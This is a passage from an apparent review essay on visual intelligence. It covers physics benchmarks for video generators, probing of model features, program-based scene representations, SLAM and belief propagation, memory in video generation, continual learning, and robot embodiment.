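Physics-IQ also penalises a video that follows the laws of physics but differs from the one the researchers filmed. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two objects within the generated video.

In one test, two blocks of different mass slide down equally steep ramps with the same surface. Each accelerates at

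*a* = *g*(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the ramp and μ is the coefficient of friction. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so the blocks must arrive together, whatever the camera position, frame rate or size of the ramp. The two pushes on the door would make a similar test. Their times should differ by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, however heavy the door is.

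Principia has 529 scenes covering eight phenomena. For most of them, the score compares two quantities, *F*₁ and *F*₂, that should be equal:

*S* = 1 − |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / (|*F*₁| + |*F*₂|)

This is fairly forgiving. If one block took 1 second and the other 1.5, the video would still score 0.8.

| Model | Overall | Sliding blocks | Falling balls | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 0.419 | 0.709 | 0.540 | 0.017 |
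| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.409 | 0.852 | 0.295 | 0.054 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.379 | 0.387 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion | 0.205 | 0.307 | 0.220 | 0.067 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14 billion | 0.199 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.015 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion | 0.148 | 0.078 | 0.378 | 0.074 |

All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so good looks clearly don't guarantee consistent physics.

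The collision scores are suspiciously low, though. In one version, two balls roll down a ramp from different heights and each hits a block, and the model gets credit if the faster ball pushes its block farther. Guessing the order would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests a cruder failure, such as a block that never moved. Thozhiyoor and colleagues remove videos in which the basic motion is wrong, but they acknowledge that they can't automatically separate missing or deformed objects from violations of physical laws. The overall scores probably include both kinds of error.

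They also conclude that making a network larger doesn't improve its physical consistency. But in their table, the larger Wan model scored twice as high overall as the smaller one, and the larger Cosmos model also beat the smaller one, although each larger model did worse on at least one phenomenon. The two Wan models also differ in design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the results are still more encouraging for Geirhos than the paper's summary suggests.

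Vision-language models were not much better at spotting violations than the generators were at avoiding them. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly judged whether a video obeyed the relevant law 66% of the time, and most of the others did little better than guessing.

A third benchmark, *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026), comes from Shangzhe Wu's own group. Jain and Wu used a physics simulator to make 100 scenes of objects falling, bouncing and colliding, so they knew every object's exact path in three dimensions. They tested eight models, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0. The models whose frames looked most like the simulator's tended to have the largest errors in the objects' paths (correlation 0.89). Wan2.2 had the best frame similarity, while the two versions of Seedance had the worst similarity and the most accurate paths. A small moving object barely affects a frame-similarity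 score, just as it barely affects a pixel-based training loss.

Even the best model's path error was about twice the distance that the objects actually moved. In a simple fall, a video that showed the object hanging motionless in the air would have a smaller error, so part of the error may come from the program that estimates depth in the generated videos. The ranking of the models matters more than the absolute figures. Frame similarity would tend to be a poor basis for choosing a video model to predict how a robot's surroundings will behave.

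### Physics inside the model that the video doesn't show

A bad video is weak evidence that a model contains no information about physics, because the information may be present without affecting the output. Researchers test for that information separately by examining the model's internal features.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from research on babies, who tend to look longer at impossible events. They showed V-JEPA, which had not been trained for this task, pairs of videos that were the same except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured surprise as the distance between the features V-JEPA predicted for the coming frames and those of the actual frames, and counted the video with more surprise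 as the model's choice of the impossible one.

V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on the IntPhys dataset, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each model and type of event, the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best result.

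The successes mostly involved objects continuing to exist and keeping their shape. A smaller V-JEPA did not significantly beat untrained networks on collisions or on the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other. V-JEPA would probably register that the door's handle had vanished, but there is much less reason to think that it represents what a push would do.

Video generators may still encode physics even though pixel prediction failed this test. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran a generator's noise removal backwards on real clips, from clean video to noise, and recorded the network's activity. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate possible events from impossible ones. On unseen videos, the probe averaged 81% across IntPhys and InfLevel with a small version of Wan, and 71% with a version of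 V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed clips, before they entered the generator, got 50%, so the generator itself must have produced the information.

This result need not contradict what Garrido and colleagues found, because the tests measure different things. Esmati and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples to identify impossible clips, while Garrido and colleagues gave no labels. The probe's success shows that a trained classifier can find the information in the generator, but not whether the generator uses it well.

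Jain and Wu's probes could easily read from Wan2.2's activity where each object was and whether it was touching something, but did poorly on its speed and rotation. When Jain and Wu removed the part of the activity that carried position, Wan's denoising error rose much more than when they removed a random part of the same size, so Wan evidently relies on position. The network might still work out speed by comparing positions at different times, which would be harder for a simple probe to detect. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) also concludes that video generators construct physical information during denoising rather than just copying it from their input.

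If generators contain this information, it should be possible to improve their physics without retraining them, and several groups have done so. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) describes a small program that judges a video's plausibility from the generator's activity partway through generation and steers it accordingly. *Proprio* (2026) uses the generator's own denoising behaviour to choose and refine videos. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the physics problem to how people sample videos from a model. Benchmark scores therefore understate what the models have learned.

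Telling possible events from impossible ones falls well short of representing mass. Esmati and colleagues report that probes can recover physical variables from clips of simple two-dimensional simulations. But in ordinary footage, large objects are usually heavy and wet floors are usually slippery, so a probe that seems to detect mass may only be detecting size.

To separate the two, a test has to change the property while keeping the picture the same. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) does this by giving a generator the same first frame and task with two descriptions, one of which states a property that conflicts with how the object looks, such as a large box being very light. The paper calls ignoring the description "physical property blindness". *PhysResponse* (2026) also uses controlled changes to test the physics of generated video.

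In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) built a two-dimensional simulator to test whether video models learn laws that carry over to new situations. According to Esmati and colleagues' account of this and related work, larger models still failed outside the range of their training data and imitated the nearest example they had seen. A model of appearances would behave this way, and this is the best evidence for Wu and Wu's worry. The probes suggest that current generators represent where objects are and which ones are touching, but there is much less evidence that they represent mass and friction in a form they can apply to unfamiliar cases.

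### Recovering a scene as a program

Wu and Wu prefer to make the structure an explicit target of learning. Their approach goes back to an old idea in vision research called analysis by synthesis: guess what is in the scene, draw the guess, compare the drawing with the image, and correct the guess. In symbols, the system looks for the scene *s* that minimises

*D*(*x*, *R*(*s*)) + *C*(*s*)

where *x* is the image, *R*(*s*) is the picture that a renderer draws of the scene, *D* measures the difference between them and *C* is a penalty for unlikely scenes.

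The penalty is necessary because different scenes can produce the same image. From straight ahead and far away, a door 0.8 metres wide that stands open at 60 degrees appears 0.8 × cos 60° = 0.4 metres wide, so it has the same outline as a closed door 0.4 metres wide. Video helps distinguish the two. If the wider door swings back to 30 degrees, it appears 0.69 metres wide, and a rigid panel 0.4 metres across could not appear that wide.

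A program is a natural way to write down many of these guesses. *The Scene Language* (2024), which Jiajun Wu co-wrote, represents a scene with a program for its hierarchy and repetition, words for what each thing is, and embeddings (lists of numbers) for exactly how each thing looks. A pretrained language model infers all this from text or an image, and a graphics renderer turns it into a picture.

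Here is a made-up example in the same spirit, for a corridor with three identical doors:

```
def door(angle):
    assert 0 <= angle <= 100
    panel = box("door", width=0.8, height=2.0, look=v1)
    knob = ball("handle", radius=0.03, look=v2)
    attach(knob, panel, across=0.72, up=1.0)
    return hinge(panel, edge="left", turn=angle)

for i in range(3):
    place(door(angle=0), x=1.2 * i)
```

The loop records that the doors are copies of one design. The words "door" and "handle" name the parts, while v1 and v2 stand for embeddings of details that are hard to describe, such as the grain of the oak and the wear on the brass. If the photograph shows the handles on the left, the rendered picture won't match it. Moving the hinge to the right edge and the handle to the left will fix the mismatch.

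The program is also easy to edit and check. Setting the second door's angle to 60 opens that door and moves its handle to a point 0.36 metres along the wall from the hinge and 0.62 metres out from the wall. Setting the angle to 140 stops the program with an error. Making the same edit to a generated video would require asking for a new clip, in which the other two doors might also change.

But this program contains no mass, so it can't be used to calculate how long a push will take to open the door. Adding "mass=20" and running the program in a physics simulator would give the 1.1 seconds from earlier. However, the mass can't be determined from one photograph. Even a video of someone opening the door reveals only the ratio of force to mass, because a hard push on a heavy door can look the same as a gentle push on a light one.

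### Coding agents as a source of structure

Wu and Wu respond to the bitter lesson by arguing that the fault lies in how researchers obtain structure. This response only works if there is a better source of structure than people writing it by hand. They propose agents built on language models, which have become very good at writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. A program that describes an object can go through the same cycle, because a computer can run it, render the object and compare the result with an image.

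*Articraft* (2026), which Shangzhe Wu co-wrote, describes an agent that has built more than 10,000 3D objects with moving parts. The agent edits a program, runs it and repairs the problems that automatic checks find in the code and geometry. It doesn't look at rendered images of its work, so it leaves out the visual part of the cycle that Wu and Wu have in mind.

In *CaP-X* (2026), co-authored by Jiajun Wu, the agents do receive visual feedback. They write programs that control robots by combining ready-made functions for perception and movement. Several rounds of feedback, including comparisons of what the robot's cameras see, made the agents substantially more robust, even when the functions were very basic. The best agent came close to human reliability on several tasks without extra training. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a November follow-up to this line of work, the agent refines its program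 on a real robot and can ask for demonstrations. The finished program then runs without the agent. The developers tested these programs in 30 trials on each of eight tasks.

The amount of structure is growing. *RFW-A* (2026), from October, reports 400,000 objects with moving parts in 500 categories, also made by agents. That is about 40 times as many as Articraft had produced in May, and it answers the complaint that people would have to build everything by hand. It answers the complaint about learning less well, since an agent can produce many cupboards without getting better at understanding a mechanism it has never seen.

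Wu and Wu acknowledge that present agents rely heavily on functions people give them and on what a language model already contains about everyday objects, and that performance falls as researchers remove this help. In the corridor program, somebody had to supply the "hinge" function, and the fact that doors have hinges came from the language model. Much of the structure in these systems therefore comes from text and from programmers, which is awkward for a theory of *visual* intelligence, though it may not matter for building a useful robot.

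The white paper's examples of what language leaves out raise a further difficulty. Dough under a rolling pin has no joints or fixed parts, and a short program would describe it badly. The white paper would leave such things to embeddings, but an embedding that captures only how dough looks, and not how it responds to pressure, has the same problem as the video of the falling cup.

Wu and Wu care most about whether a system can extract its abstractions from what it observes. This is not especially hard for a single door. As the door swings, every point on it stays the same distance from the hinge line, so a program that tracks a few points can find the line without being given the word "hinge". It is harder to recognise that the same idea applies to a laptop and a pair of scissors. Wu and Wu expect a system that reuses structure to need less effort for the hundredth object than for the first.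 Researchers could measure that effort directly by testing an agent with no ready-made hinge function on unfamiliar mechanisms.

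## Spatial memory and continual learning

A system that needs less effort for its hundredth cupboard than for its first must retain something from the earlier ones. Most of the models discussed so far retain nothing, because their developers train them once and then fix the weights. A video generator is the same model after producing a minute of kitchen footage as it was before. It has no lasting record of where things are, which it would need to show the same kitchen when the camera returns, and it can't learn from the experience to do better on the next kitchen.

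Engineers can build a system that has spatial memory but no continual learning, or the reverse. Robots have kept maps for decades without learning anything new about what they map, and a model could keep learning about kitchens for years without remembering which drawer holds the spoons.

### How a robot builds a map

A robot could easily draw a map if it always knew its exact position, or work out its position if it had a perfect map. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is for robots that have neither a perfect map nor an exact position. The program repeats the same few steps to work out both.

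The program first predicts where the robot is now, using its last position and a measure of its movement, such as how far the wheels have turned. Wheels slip, so the uncertainty grows with every move. The program then picks out distinctive points in the camera image and matches them to landmarks on the map. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) divides this matching into a short-term part, which follows a point from one frame to the next, and a long-term part, which connects a new measurement to a landmark recorded much earlier.

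Next comes the correction. Suppose that, according to the map and the predicted position, a wall is 2.0 metres ahead, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. A sensor measures 2.3 metres, with a typical error of 0.1. The program weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the error:

precisions: 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/0.1² = 100

distance = (25 × 2.0 + 100 × 2.3) / (25 + 100) = 2.24 metres

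error = 1/√125 ≈ 0.09 metres

The result is closer to the sensor's figure because the sensor is more precise. If the two original errors are independent, the new error is smaller than either of them.

The wall is now 24 centimetres further from the robot than predicted. Either the robot is further back than the program estimated or the wall is further away, so the program corrects both positions in proportion to the squares of their errors. If the original 0.2 metres came from an error of 0.16 metres in the robot's position and 0.12 metres in the wall's, the program moves the robot back 15 centimetres on the map and the wall forward 9 centimetres.

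Small errors still build up. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree will be 87 centimetres off course after 50 metres. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022) notes that even the most accurate estimators drift in this way. Loop closure corrects the drift when the robot returns to a place it has mapped before. The program recognises the place, adds the constraint that the two positions are the same, and spreads the discrepancy back along the route. A false match can ruin the map, for example by merging two similar corridors into one, so the program also has to reject doubtful matches.

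### Passing corrections through a graph

Moving the wall on the map affects the estimated position of everything the robot has measured relative to it. SLAM programs record these connections in a factor graph. Its variables are the unknowns, such as the positions of the robot and the wall, and its factors are the measurements and assumptions that connect them. SLAM programs usually solve for all the variables together, which requires a processor with access to the whole graph.

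In *FutureMapping 2*, Davison and Ortiz (2019) make the case for Gaussian belief propagation, in which each part of the graph communicates only with its neighbours. Every message is an estimate with a precision. As Ortiz, Evans and Davison (2021), in *A visual introduction to Gaussian Belief Propagation*, explain, the method repeats three operations:

1. Each variable combines the messages from its factors by adding up their precisions, as in the wall example.
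2. It sends an estimate to each factor, leaving out whatever came from that factor.
3. Each factor combines the estimate with its own measurement and sends the result to the variable on its other side.

Suppose the robot is standing still with a bookcase between it and the wall. The current estimate of the bookcase's position is 1.6 metres, with an error of 0.2. A factor records that the bookcase is 0.5 metres in front of the wall, with an error of 0.1. The message from the wall's side puts the bookcase at 2.24 − 0.5 = 1.74 metres, with an error of √(0.09² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.13. Combining this with the old estimate gives a new estimate of 1.70 metres.

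The program also sends a message from the bookcase to the wall. It uses the bookcase's original estimate of 1.6 metres, because the new estimate of 1.70 already includes evidence from the wall and using it would count that evidence twice. The message puts the wall at 2.1 metres with a precision of 20, which changes the wall's distance to (125 × 2.24 + 20 × 2.1) / 145 = 2.22 metres.

If the graph has no loops, one sweep of messages in each direction gives the exact answer. A robot that returns to a familiar place creates a loop, and the messages then have to circulate repeatedly. Ortiz, Evans and Davison point out that this process isn't guaranteed to converge. If it does, the estimates are correct, but their calculated uncertainty can be too small because some evidence is counted more than once.

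The graph becomes accurate locally before it becomes accurate as a whole. Davison and Ortiz simulated 20 positions connected by 50 measurements. After six rounds, the positions were about right relative to their neighbours, but the whole map took 171 rounds to match the exact solution. Local accuracy is mostly what a robot needs to reach for a cup.

The order of the messages has little effect on the answer, though it changes how many are needed. On a simple chain of 41 points, an orderly sweep there and back took 160 messages, while sending messages at random took several thousand and gave the same answer.

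### Davison's case for matching the map to the chip

Davison wants to go from SLAM to what he calls Spatial AI, in which devices represent their surroundings richly enough to interact with them in the ways people can. His examples include a robot that could tidy a messy kitchen and a light wearable device that improves its owner's memory. The wearable would have to run all day on a small battery.

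Moving data around a chip uses energy, so Davison expects the many small cores of future chips to exchange data mainly with their neighbours. A map has a similar structure, since most measurements connect things that are close together. Engineers could therefore lay the map's graph out across the chip and let each core update its own part. Davison would also put processors inside the camera, so that it could send out something like "moved two centimetres left" instead of a stream of video.

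Some evidence suggests that this can be fast. *Bundle Adjustment on a Graph Processor* (Ortiz, Pupilli and colleagues, 2020) reports that belief propagation on a Graphcore chip with 1,216 cores refined 125 camera positions and 1,919 points in less than 40 milliseconds, compared with 1,450 milliseconds for a standard program on an ordinary processor. But the two programs ran on very different hardware, and Davison and Ortiz had already conceded that belief propagation doesn't compete on an ordinary processor because it needs so many rounds. The advantage depends on chips like Graphcore's becoming common, and GPUs still dominate AI.

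Kim, Alzugaray and colleagues (2026), in *PixVOD*, took the idea much further by giving each pixel its own processor. A 128 × 128 pixel image uses 16,384 processors, each making its own estimate of the camera's motion and the distance to the surface. The method worked in a GPU simulation, mostly with the true surface directions supplied. A conventional solver with access to the whole image converged faster and was more accurate.

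The experiment also exposed a weakness in the argument from locality. The camera's motion is the same for every pixel, so all 16,384 processors have to reach the same estimate of it. If only neighbouring pixels are connected, this could take many rounds, and the researchers used a hierarchy of longer connections in their main tests. Existing chips of this type have too little memory to run the program, so the energy saving that motivates the idea is still untested.

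### Learned and designed parts in the same system

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is unusual in AI because neural networks haven't become the dominant method. Davison says in the white paper that the best methods for localisation and sparse maps are still mostly hand-designed. For detailed maps, researchers tend to combine hand-designed methods with neural networks.

He gives the example of MASt3R-SLAM, which he built with two colleagues (Murai, Dexheimer and Davison, 2024). The learned part is a network called MASt3R. Like VGGT, it turns images directly into 3D points, but it takes only two images at a time. Hand-designed code does most of the rest. It matches the points, tracks the camera, closes loops and adjusts the whole map. It also merges repeated measurements of a point by taking a weighted average, as in the wall example, with the network's confidence values as weights.

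The designed parts made the system practical. MASt3R's own matching method took two seconds per pair of images, while the new code took two milliseconds. The complete system ran at about 15 frames a second on a powerful desktop computer. On a standard set of indoor videos, its average position error was 3.0 centimetres, compared with 3.8 for DROID-SLAM, the system behind much of the recent progress. Without loop closure, the new system's error rose to 6.4 centimetres. On footage from a small drone, DROID-SLAM was more accurate, with an error of 2.2 centimetres compared with the new system's 4.1.

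Newer networks build the map as the video comes in, and many of them drift. *Anchor3R* (2026) attributes this to having one network handle local geometry, past information and long-range consistency together, which makes it hard for later observations to correct accumulated errors. To reduce drift, *CLoSeR* (2026) builds loop closure into the network, and it reports accurate, drift-free reconstruction over distances of a kilometre or more. *F² SLAM* (2026) instead adds the network's predictions to a conventional optimiser as factors, which the optimiser can revise as new evidence arrives.

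Davison expects this kind of convergence. He thinks the demands of real products will push both approaches towards a similar design, so it matters less whether engineers add learned modules to a designed system or structure to a learned one. The two October papers fit his prediction well, though the systems that companies put in robots will be a better test.

### Why generated videos forget a room

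Deva Ramanan gives the example of a generated walk through a house. A viewer who returns to the living room after five minutes would expect it to look the same. At 24 frames a second, that is 7,200 frames. If the model compares every part of every frame with every other part, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the video's length, so a five-minute video needs about 1,400 times as many as an eight-second one. Developers therefore usually limit the model's input to the most recent part of the video.

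Once the living room has dropped out of that stretch, the model's input contains no record of what it looked like. The model then generates a room that would be plausible in such a house, but the sofa may be different. *Memorize When Needed* (2026) shows this happening when the camera turns away and back. When a separate memory was added, the model restored the original living room, including two chairs beside the dining table.

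Ramanan proposes a fixed-size memory that the model would update at each new frame, as older recurrent networks did. He suggests that a 3D reconstruction, built as the video progresses, could serve as this memory and keep the rooms consistent. A 3D map isn't strictly fixed in size, since it grows as the camera explores new rooms, but walking round the same room for an hour adds very little to it.

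*Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes systems that store 3D geometry in this way, and others that keep selected frames and retrieve those that overlap with the current view. *DecMem* (2026) points out that stored geometry can be no better than the program that estimates it, and that errors build up over time. *DecMem* uses a learned memory and reports consistent videos about a minute long.

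Limiting a model's memory may even improve its results. *Keepsake* (2026) describes a method that discards stored views, regardless of their age, when the memory already holds good substitutes for them. In tests with two existing video systems, this produced better long videos than keeping everything, and used much less memory. That is encouraging for Ramanan, since it suggests that accumulating old frames can worsen the model's output.

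*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It moved the camera away from a scene and back, up to three times, and compared each return with the original view. It tested nine models on 200 scenes that should stay the same and 60 in which something should happen while the camera is elsewhere. The models' memory got worse with repeated returns, even when the camera had come back to the right position. The videos lasted only about 20 to 35 seconds, far short of Ramanan's five minutes.

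HY-WorldPlay was best on all seven measures of static memory, but it started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show. A model can easily keep a scene consistent by keeping it still. But if someone leaves a bath running, it should be fuller when the camera returns, so a model that reproduces the original water level has failed. Davison asks for a representation that persists but also adapts as the world changes, and current video models seem to have difficulty doing both.

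Zhou and colleagues also varied how much of the past a model could use. A model given recent frames plus older frames relevant to the current view did better on most memory measures than one given the full history, and ran faster. This agrees with *Keepsake* and suggests that a longer input alone won't solve the problem.

### Asano's proposal for a system that keeps learning

Some video systems store the past by updating the model's weights while it generates, which makes it harder to separate remembering a place from learning from it. In his contribution to the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Yuki Asano goes much further, arguing that a visually intelligent system should learn throughout its "visual lifetime". It would take in video in the order it arrives, without labels, repeated reshuffling of old data, or a list of the tasks it will eventually face. He compares it to a baby, who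 learns without a set goal or language.

Developers currently deal with a changing world by collecting more data and training again. Asano hopes that a system of his kind could update its weights with about as much energy as a light bulb uses, where today's training uses as much as a city. He thinks it would probably need several parts:

- a perceptual system that turns video into objects, surfaces and movement
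- a world model that tracks geometry, identity and cause, and separates the observer's own movement from changes in the scene
- a memory that stores information over different lengths of time
- an interface through which robots, scientific instruments, search tools and people can use what the system has learned

All of these could be neural networks trained together. But Asano wants them to have different roles and to change at different speeds, because he doubts that a single uniform network can stay stable while it keeps learning. Language would come later, as a way to question and teach the system.

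Asano says the system should decide which parts of itself to change and which knowledge to keep, but he doesn't explain how, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network learns something new, it can lose much of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on new data adjusts them without accounting for the earlier tasks.

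A toy network with two weights and output *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* is enough to show this. For a picture of a kitchen, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the output should be 2. For a picture of a street, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the output should be 0. Weights of *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2 give the correct output for both pictures. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output for the current picture, and here it continues until that output is correct.

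| Stage of training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Kitchen (should be 2) | Street (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After the street | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the kitchen and street again | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training on the street halves the network's output for the kitchen, although the network has room for both. Training on the kitchen again repairs half the damage, and continuing to alternate would bring the weights arbitrarily close to 0 and 2. Ordinary training avoids the problem by shuffling the data, which keeps kitchens and streets mixed. A camera that spends the morning indoors and the afternoon outdoors doesn't provide that mixture.

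The most direct remedy is replay, in which the system stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. Replay works well, but it needs storage, and someone has to decide which examples to keep. It also conflicts with Asano's wish to avoid going back over the past.

Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. DeepMind researchers proposed a well-known version in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

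*L* = *L*(new) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the old value of a weight, *F*ᵢ measures how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ plays the same role as precision in the wall example, where the earlier estimate still affected the result after the new measurement arrived.

In the toy network, this method would get both pictures partly wrong. The kitchen picture depends equally on both weights, so the penalty pulls *w*₁ back towards 1 while the street picture pulls it towards 0. The kitchen picture only requires the two weights to add up to 2, but a separate figure for each weight can't represent that. A figure for every pair of weights could, but a network with 100 million weights would need a table of 10¹⁶ entries.

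A third option is to freeze the old weights and add new ones for each new task, which prevents forgetting but makes the model grow. Yilun Du suggests a "wake-sleep" process, in which a robot gathers experience while active and periodically stops to combine it with what it already knows. He presents this as a promising direction but does not claim that it solves the problem.

### Learning from video in order

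An earlier paper that Asano co-wrote found that training on a single long video of a walk through a city could compete with training on ImageNet on several tasks. The training program could sample that video in any order, though, and learning from video in sequence is harder. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (Carreira, King and colleagues, 2023) studied a model that predicts and adapts as a video plays, and its best results relied on a network already trained on ImageNet. *Memory Storyboard* (2025) reports that standard self-supervised learning fails on streaming video, and uses replay within a fixed amount of memory.

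Asano's newest experiment, *I Have a Stream* (Martinović, Knobel and Asano, 2026), removes both aids, starting from random weights and keeping no long-term store of old frames. The main video was a 12-hour walk around London, later extended to 95 hours with walks in other places. The team first tried three standard methods on the London video. MoCo v3, which learns by telling images apart, ended up worse at classifying ImageNet pictures than a network with no pretraining, probably because it was trained to separate frames that were nearly identical. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which handles each image separately, performed best.

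Even the MAE did worse on ordered video than on the same video shuffled. To find out why, the researchers shuffled ImageNet once and fed it to the network in that fixed order, using the same overlapping batches as for video. The network did as well as with normal training, so the overlap between consecutive batches was harmless. The problem was that each batch of video contained so many similar frames.

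Their solution, StreamMAE, keeps the same training objective but makes the frames in a batch less alike. It changes their colours, skips three quarters of them at random, and tends to crop the picture around whatever has just moved. It also switches off some of the network's layers at random during training. The table gives scores out of 100 for segmenting street scenes, after further training on labelled examples.

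| Pretraining | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| MAE, 12 hours shuffled | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| MAE, 12 hours in order | 61.3 | 58.2 |
| StreamMAE, 12 hours in order | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| StreamMAE, 95 hours in order | 68.0 | 74.0 |

StreamMAE performed as well as shuffled training, and about as well on video from kitchens and car dashboards. New footage helped more than repetition. The larger model scored 71.7 after four passes through the 12-hour video and 73.8 with 50 hours of video. This supports Ramanan's view that variety matters more than volume.

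The model sees the video in order, but it trains on each frame many times. Each batch covers about nine minutes of video, and in the 12-hour experiments the batch moved forward by only one frame at a time. Even after skipping three quarters of the frames, StreamMAE trained on each remaining frame about 500 times before it dropped out of the batch. This is still far from learning "from one datum", the phrase in the title of Asano's section of the white paper. Ninety-five hours is also a small amount of experience, since a baby is awake that long in roughly ten days.

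More importantly, Martinović and colleagues didn't test whether the final network had forgotten anything it learned in the first hour, only how useful it was for other tasks. Averaging the weights from four stages of the 95-hour run raised the street score from 74.0 to 75.5, which hints that the final network may have lost something useful that earlier versions had. But averaging can also help just by smoothing out noise in the weights. StreamMAE also covers only the perceptual part of Asano's system, with no world model, long-term memory or interface.

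### Whether a bigger Transformer would be enough

Asano says it seems obvious that a bigger Transformer (the type of network behind most current models) won't solve this problem with current ways of learning. He adds in a footnote, "Happy to be wrong, I like simplicity." In another footnote, he accepts that scaling up video generators is a reasonable bet for a practical definition of VGI.

Robert Geirhos and Zhuang Liu are more optimistic about scale. Geirhos defines visual intelligence as the ability to solve any visual task without task-specific training, which a frozen model could have. Liu thinks a model may even learn where to look through scale. A frozen model could also compensate for some of its limitations by using examples in its input and a map stored outside the network, and its developers could retrain it every few months.

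That would probably be enough for many products. It would work less well for a robot that encounters something its training barely covered, such as the transparent objects Du mentions. Examples in the input might help the robot in the short term, but they would leave its weights unchanged, and the system would have to store them and process them again every time.

Asano's experiment gives some support to both sides. With ordinary MAE training on ordered video, the larger Transformer scored lower than the small one on street scenes, 58.2 against 61.3. With StreamMAE, the larger one was ahead by 5 points. But StreamMAE is still a standard Transformer with a standard objective, and the researchers got this improvement mainly by changing how they fed it the video. At least for perception, learning from a stream may need less new machinery than Asano expects.

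## Acting in the world and choosing where to look

StreamMAE learned from footage of walks around London, so it couldn't step sideways to see past a parked van or push a gate to find out whether it was locked. Yilun Du, a roboticist at Harvard, thinks such choices are part of vision. In his contribution to the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, he argues that a system with a body can move to a better viewpoint or handle an object, and so learn things that are hard to work out from passive footage.

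### Predicting, acting and correcting

Du describes visual intelligence as a loop. The system infers what is in the scene, predicts what an action will do, acts, compares the result with the prediction and revises its model. The swinging door from the discussion of physics shows what the loop adds. Video alone couldn't reveal the door's mass, but a robot that does the pushing has a measure of the force from its own motors:

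1. **Infer.** The camera shows the size of the door, and the robot's program assumes that it weighs 20 kilograms.
2. **Predict.** A steady push of 10 newtons at the handle should open it by 60 degrees in 1.1 seconds.
3. **Act.** The robot pushes.
4. **Compare.** The door takes 2.2 seconds, twice as long as predicted.
5. **Revise.** The time grows with the square root of the mass, so the door should weigh four times as much, or 80 kilograms.

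A stiff hinge could also explain the delay. The robot can check by letting go of the door halfway. A heavy door on a free hinge will keep swinging, while a light door on a stiff hinge will soon stop. Du cares most about this kind of deliberate test, because a collection of videos may not include it.

The example shows that acting is an efficient way to get some kinds of information. Du's larger claim, that embodiment is more than an application of visual intelligence, is harder to establish. David Fouhey's colleagues in solar physics cannot act on the Sun, but they learn about it from images and other instruments. A system that had watched enough doors might also guess a new door's weight fairly well from its material and thickness.

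### The kitten experiment

Du's biological evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised pairs of kittens in darkness, apart from a few hours a day in a striped carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same thing. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour. Those that rode did not stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and they did not reliably avoid an apparent drop.

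This is good evidence that kittens can't learn to move through the world just by seeing it move. But the tests measured whether the animals could use sight to guide their bodies, not whether the passengers could tell objects apart. The passengers also caught up within days once they could run around in the light, so they may have lacked only the connection between what they saw and how they moved.

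A machine may similarly need some experience of its own movements before it can control a body by sight. V-JEPA and StreamMAE have already learned something useful from passive video, and the experiment doesn't rule out learning about objects or space that way. If anything, the kittens' quick recovery is encouraging for engineers who want to train a model on other people's videos and then teach it to control a robot.

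### Planning with an imagined video

Many robot developers build a vision-language-action model by training a vision-language model further to output movements. But recordings of robots are scarce compared with web text and images. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Du, tried using a video generator instead.

Their robot receives a photograph of the scene and an instruction such as "open this door". It then works in four steps:

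1. A video model generates a three-second clip of a human hand doing the task.
2. One network estimates the shape and orientation of the hand in each frame. Another estimates depth and camera position, which together give the wrist's path in 3D.
3. A program finds the robot finger positions that best match the human ones.
4. Another program calculates how the arm's joints must turn to carry the wrist along its path.

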